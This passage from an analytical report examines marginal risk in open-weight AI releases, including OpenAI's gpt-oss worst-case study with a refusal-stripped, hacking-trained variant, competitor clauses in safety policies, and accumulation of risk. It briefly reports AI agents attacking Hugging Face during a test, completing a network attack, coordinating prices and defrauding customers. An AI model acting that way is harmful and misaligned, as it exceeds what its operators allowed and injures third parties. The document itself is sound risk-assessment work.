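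On monitoring and recall, the signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that defenders need capable models too, but such models help a victim respond and don't stop an agent at its source. Amodei's proposed tests would take place before release, while a developer can still withhold the weights. However, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test, so wider testing would need much better containment than OpenAI had in July.

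### What belongs on each side

A fair comparison has to include harm that closed access fails to prevent and defence that it obstructs. Let $D$ be the harm done by the developer's own agents before any release, $U$ the harm done by users' agents, and $L$ the extra damage that attacks do because defenders can't get a model to help them. The marginal risk of publishing the weights is then

$$M = (D + U_{\text{open}} + L_{\text{open}}) - (D + U_{\text{closed}} + L_{\text{closed}}),$$

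which simplifies to

$$M = (U_{\text{open}} - U_{\text{closed}}) - (L_{\text{closed}} - L_{\text{open}}).$$

The attack on Hugging Face belongs in $D$, which cancels out if the developer would test the model the same way whatever it planned to release. $D$ would not cancel if, for example, planning to publish made a company test more carefully or secrecy allowed it to test more recklessly. There is little evidence either way.

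The refused forensic requests belong in $L_{\text{closed}}$, and $U_{\text{closed}}$ includes everything customers do before a provider catches them, as in the GTG-1002 campaign. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. This may well be true of $U$, because publishing the weights adds users whom no provider can stop, but it doesn't hold by definition for $M$, since $L$ can fall.

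The benefit to defenders also has to be measured against the models they already have. GLM-5.2 was already public in July, so Hugging Face could have used it regardless of what was released later. If a new open-weight model did the same analysis in six hours instead of eight, publishing it would save two hours, not the days that GLM-5.2 saved. Vetted access to closed models would further reduce the benefit of publishing, because defenders could get help without attackers getting the same model.

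## Judging a release in advance: OpenAI's gpt-oss study

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in August 2025. The company could not take the weights back once they were released, so it tried to find out beforehand how much harm a determined adversary could do with the model. Its study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, is a rare example of a developer measuring marginal risk before a release.

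### Testing the model an attacker would build

Developers had usually estimated the harm an open-weight model might do from how often it refused unsafe requests. The refusal rate describes the model as released, but it is weak evidence of how an altered copy will behave. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its refusals have since appeared.

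OpenAI therefore built the altered model itself. It imagined an adversary who had machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, specialised data and at least a million dollars for processor time, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. It made a version that almost never refused and trained it further in biology and hacking. If this version fell short of what was already available, a version made by an ordinary criminal presumably would too.

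OpenAI used its closed model o3 as part of the benchmark for "already available". It had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On four more tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. The altered gpt-oss was generally the best of the open-weight models, but the comparison favored it because OpenAI hadn't given the others the same extra training and tools. On most of the tests, another open-weight model matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss without browsing.

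Training the model on 264 challenges from hacking competitions raised its score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and no version beat o3. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, where an agent has to chain many steps together, and every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but that many on a live system would probably attract attention.

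OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities already available and that the overall marginal risk was small. The evidence supports this reasonably well for biology. For hacking, the study compared gpt-oss only with o3, so it doesn't show whether gpt-oss, even if weaker than o3, was better than the open-weight models already in circulation. The zero scores on the simulated networks are more reassuring, because a model that can't complete any of them adds little whatever it is compared with. That reassurance didn't last long, because less than a year later Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack.

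METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods and made 17 recommendations, so Özcan and colleagues go too far when they complain that OpenAI decided without external oversight. But OpenAI still made the release decision itself, and it limited the review to proposals that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI says it asked outsiders to check its work, not repeat it, because the training was so expensive.

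### What the study left out for agents

OpenAI's safety policy also tracks a third danger, AI self-improvement, but the researchers didn't train gpt-oss for it. They considered the model far from High in this area and thought a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

The model card, the safety document that OpenAI published with gpt-oss, includes three tests of self-improvement. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, OpenAI PRs whether it can reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's staff, and PaperBench whether it can reproduce published AI research. The tasks in all three have a definite end. A model could bankrupt a shop it runs or send thousands of spam emails whether it scored well or badly on them.

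The study didn't test whether gpt-oss could work unattended for weeks, earn money, obtain computing power, copy itself to other machines or recover from failure. Tests for some of these abilities already existed, including Vending-Bench and RepliBench. OpenAI had less reason to test replication because it no longer treated it as an ability that could delay a release.

The hacking results give some indirect evidence of how well gpt-oss could handle open-ended work. Most failures came from poor general work habits rather than a lack of hacking skill. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, abandoned promising approaches too soon and guessed at answers. An agent with these habits would probably have run a shop badly, so gpt-oss was presumably a weak open-ended agent in August 2025.

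But a better agent framework might correct some of these habits. OpenAI's researchers list their simple frameworks as a limitation and cite earlier work in which agents did better when frameworks helped them track their progress and delegate to other agents. People can also keep improving frameworks after a developer publishes the weights. OpenClaw launched three months after gpt-oss, so no assessment before gpt-oss's release could have tested the two together.

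The study's description of its imagined adversary is also incomplete for this purpose. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing adversaries by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI specified the skill and the money but not how long the adversary would keep trying, which matters a great deal for an agent that can run for months.

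### How small increases add up

Some industries limit absolute (total) risk instead of marginal risk. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). AI developers have no comparable figure, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating their probability. Marginal risk is easier to measure, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that openness should be judged by it.

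A marginal risk should still be stated as an absolute amount, not a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Small increases can also accumulate. OpenAI's researchers warn that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach High or beyond without any single one making a clear jump. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about successive releases whose marginal risks each look acceptable. Suppose that ten releases in a row each add 5 per cent to the best ability already available. The total increase is

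$$1.05^{10} - 1 \approx 0.63,$$

or 63 per cent, although every release passed as a small step.

Assessors might not even detect such small increases. A 5 per cent rise from a test score of 50 is only 2.5 points, and some margins of error in OpenAI's study were several points wide. Assessors could reasonably find no clear difference from the previous model ten times in a row.

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. If a rule allowed a total increase of 20 per cent over a fixed baseline, the fourth release in the example would break it, since $1.05^4$ is about 1.22. If the baseline moved up with every release, all ten releases would comply, because each adds only 5 per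 cent to the one before.

Harm may not rise in proportion to ability. The first nine releases might do no damage because the models can't quite finish an attack, and the tenth might do a great deal because it can finish one. Defenders also get the new models. So harm could rise by much more or much less than 63 per cent, and comparing each model only with the one before it won't show which.

### When an equivalent model already exists

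Defenders of open release can reply that keeping one model closed achieves little if people can download another just as good. The history of gpt-oss supports them. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. If OpenAI had kept gpt-oss closed, a patient adversary might have had to wait only those weeks for a similar model, while researchers and businesses would have lost a useful one.

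This argument holds only if malicious users know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines these conditions in the related case of a company lowering its safeguards to match a rival's. A competent hacker probably meets the first two conditions. The third is less certain, because two models with different strengths can do more together than either can alone.

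Accidents are a bigger problem for the argument, because they increase with the number of users. Suppose one shop agent in 1,000 defrauds customers without its owner's knowledge. If a new model is so easy to run that 50,000 more shops adopt an agent, 50 more agents will defraud customers, even if an equally capable but less convenient model was already available. The gpt-oss study compares models only by test scores, though it acknowledges that ease of use could matter too.

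The argument also fails when everyone relies on it. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* describes a hypothetical careless laboratory with a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. A second, equally careless laboratory would nearly double the danger, so the first does not excuse the second. A comment on the post considers three developers with an independent 80 per cent chance each. If that is the chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 96 per cent with two developers and 99.2 per cent with three. Each developer could truthfully say it adds only 3.2 percentage points, but the risk would fall to zero if all three stopped.

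So the reply is a good one for a single developer that can't influence the others and is worried about criminals who would easily switch models. But it is a poor basis for an industry standard, because a standard can change what all developers do at once.

### Marginal-risk clauses in safety policies

Several companies have nevertheless written the argument into their safety policies. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published such policies, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six considered marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

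| Company | What its policy allowed or compared, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may relax safeguards if a rival releases a High-risk model without comparable ones, provided that this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it says so publicly and that it stays more protective than the rival. |
| Anthropic | It may lower required safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones, and would then press the US government to act. |
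| Google DeepMind | It may adjust the security of its weights if similar public models have weaker security. |
| Meta | A model counts as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". |
| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models. |
| Amazon | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools. |

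Meta's definition oddly implies that if two models could each make the same catastrophe possible, neither would count as critical, because the catastrophe could still happen with the other. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

OpenAI's conditions are stricter, but they require the company to judge how capable a rival's model is and how well its safeguards work. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably, since they struggle to evaluate even their own models. They also point out that the same reasoning would sound strange from an airline that asked its regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

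These clauses mean that publishing one model could weaken the safeguards on others. Since no provider monitors a self-hosted model, a rival company could easily conclude that the model's safeguards aren't comparable and relax its own. Closed agents might then be supervised less, even for shop owners who had never downloaded the open-weight model. An assessment of only the new model's capabilities would miss this effect.

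The framework by Tse and colleagues sorts open-weight releases into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone in which the developer suspends the release. Developers should set lower danger thresholds than for closed models. They should also judge a model by what a well-resourced adversary could turn it into, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The framework only partly addresses accumulation. It recommends the most intensive testing for models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter measures for those well below it. A developer that always stayed well below could therefore keep qualifying for the lighter measures while its models became much more capable. The framework limits this by setting red lines for unacceptable outcomes, which apply regardless of what competitors have released, and by recommending that developers periodically review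 whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. How much growth is too much remains a matter of judgment, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still lists accumulation across the industry as unsolved.

Tse and colleagues also ask developers to repeat tests when a model's tools or agent abilities change. That would help with frameworks like OpenClaw. But if the weights are already public, a bad result can only help defenders and guide the decision about the next model.

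### The six steps for a profit-seeking agent

Suppose a developer publishes a capable open-weight model today, and shop owners run it on their own machines and tell it to make as much money as possible. Applying the six steps of the framework by Kapoor and colleagues gives an uneven picture of the marginal risk.

| Step | What the evidence covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Simulated shop agents have coordinated prices. How often real ones would cheat, spam or defraud is unclear. | Partly measured |
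| 2. Establish the existing risk | Token counts show heavy use of agents on both open-weight and closed models, but not how much harm they do. | Unknown |
| 3. Establish the existing defences | Owners' settings stopped the Zhuhai agent's attacks. There is no similar record for fraud checks or price-fixing law against shop agents. | Partly measured |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | Tests cover ability, price and some refusals. They don't compare an agent's conduct with and without a provider watching. | Partly measured |
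| 5. Ask how easy the new risk is to defend against | Marketplaces could use the same model to detect bad agents, but how well this would work is untested. | Unknown |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | The capability lag and hardware costs have rough estimates. The number of self-hosters does not. | Partly measured |

Step 1 would also have to include owners who intend no harm.

Developers could improve step 4 fairly cheaply by running the same simulated shop on the new model, the best open-weight model already available, and a closed model with its provider's usual controls switched on. They would then count the runs in which the agent broke the law or a marketplace's rules. If two of the models had true violation rates of 2 and 3 per cent, telling them apart reliably would take about 3,900 runs of each. At the earlier estimate of $7 a run, that would cost about $27,000 per model,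 a small fraction of the budget OpenAI gave its imagined adversary. Newer models may cost more to run, and the closed model's provider would have to cooperate without treating the test accounts specially.

Even a large simulation can't measure the real rate of harm or how quickly a payment company would notice a dishonest shop. For steps 2, 3 and 5, researchers would need complaint and fraud records from marketplaces and payment companies, and a way to tell which shops used agents and which models those agents ran on.
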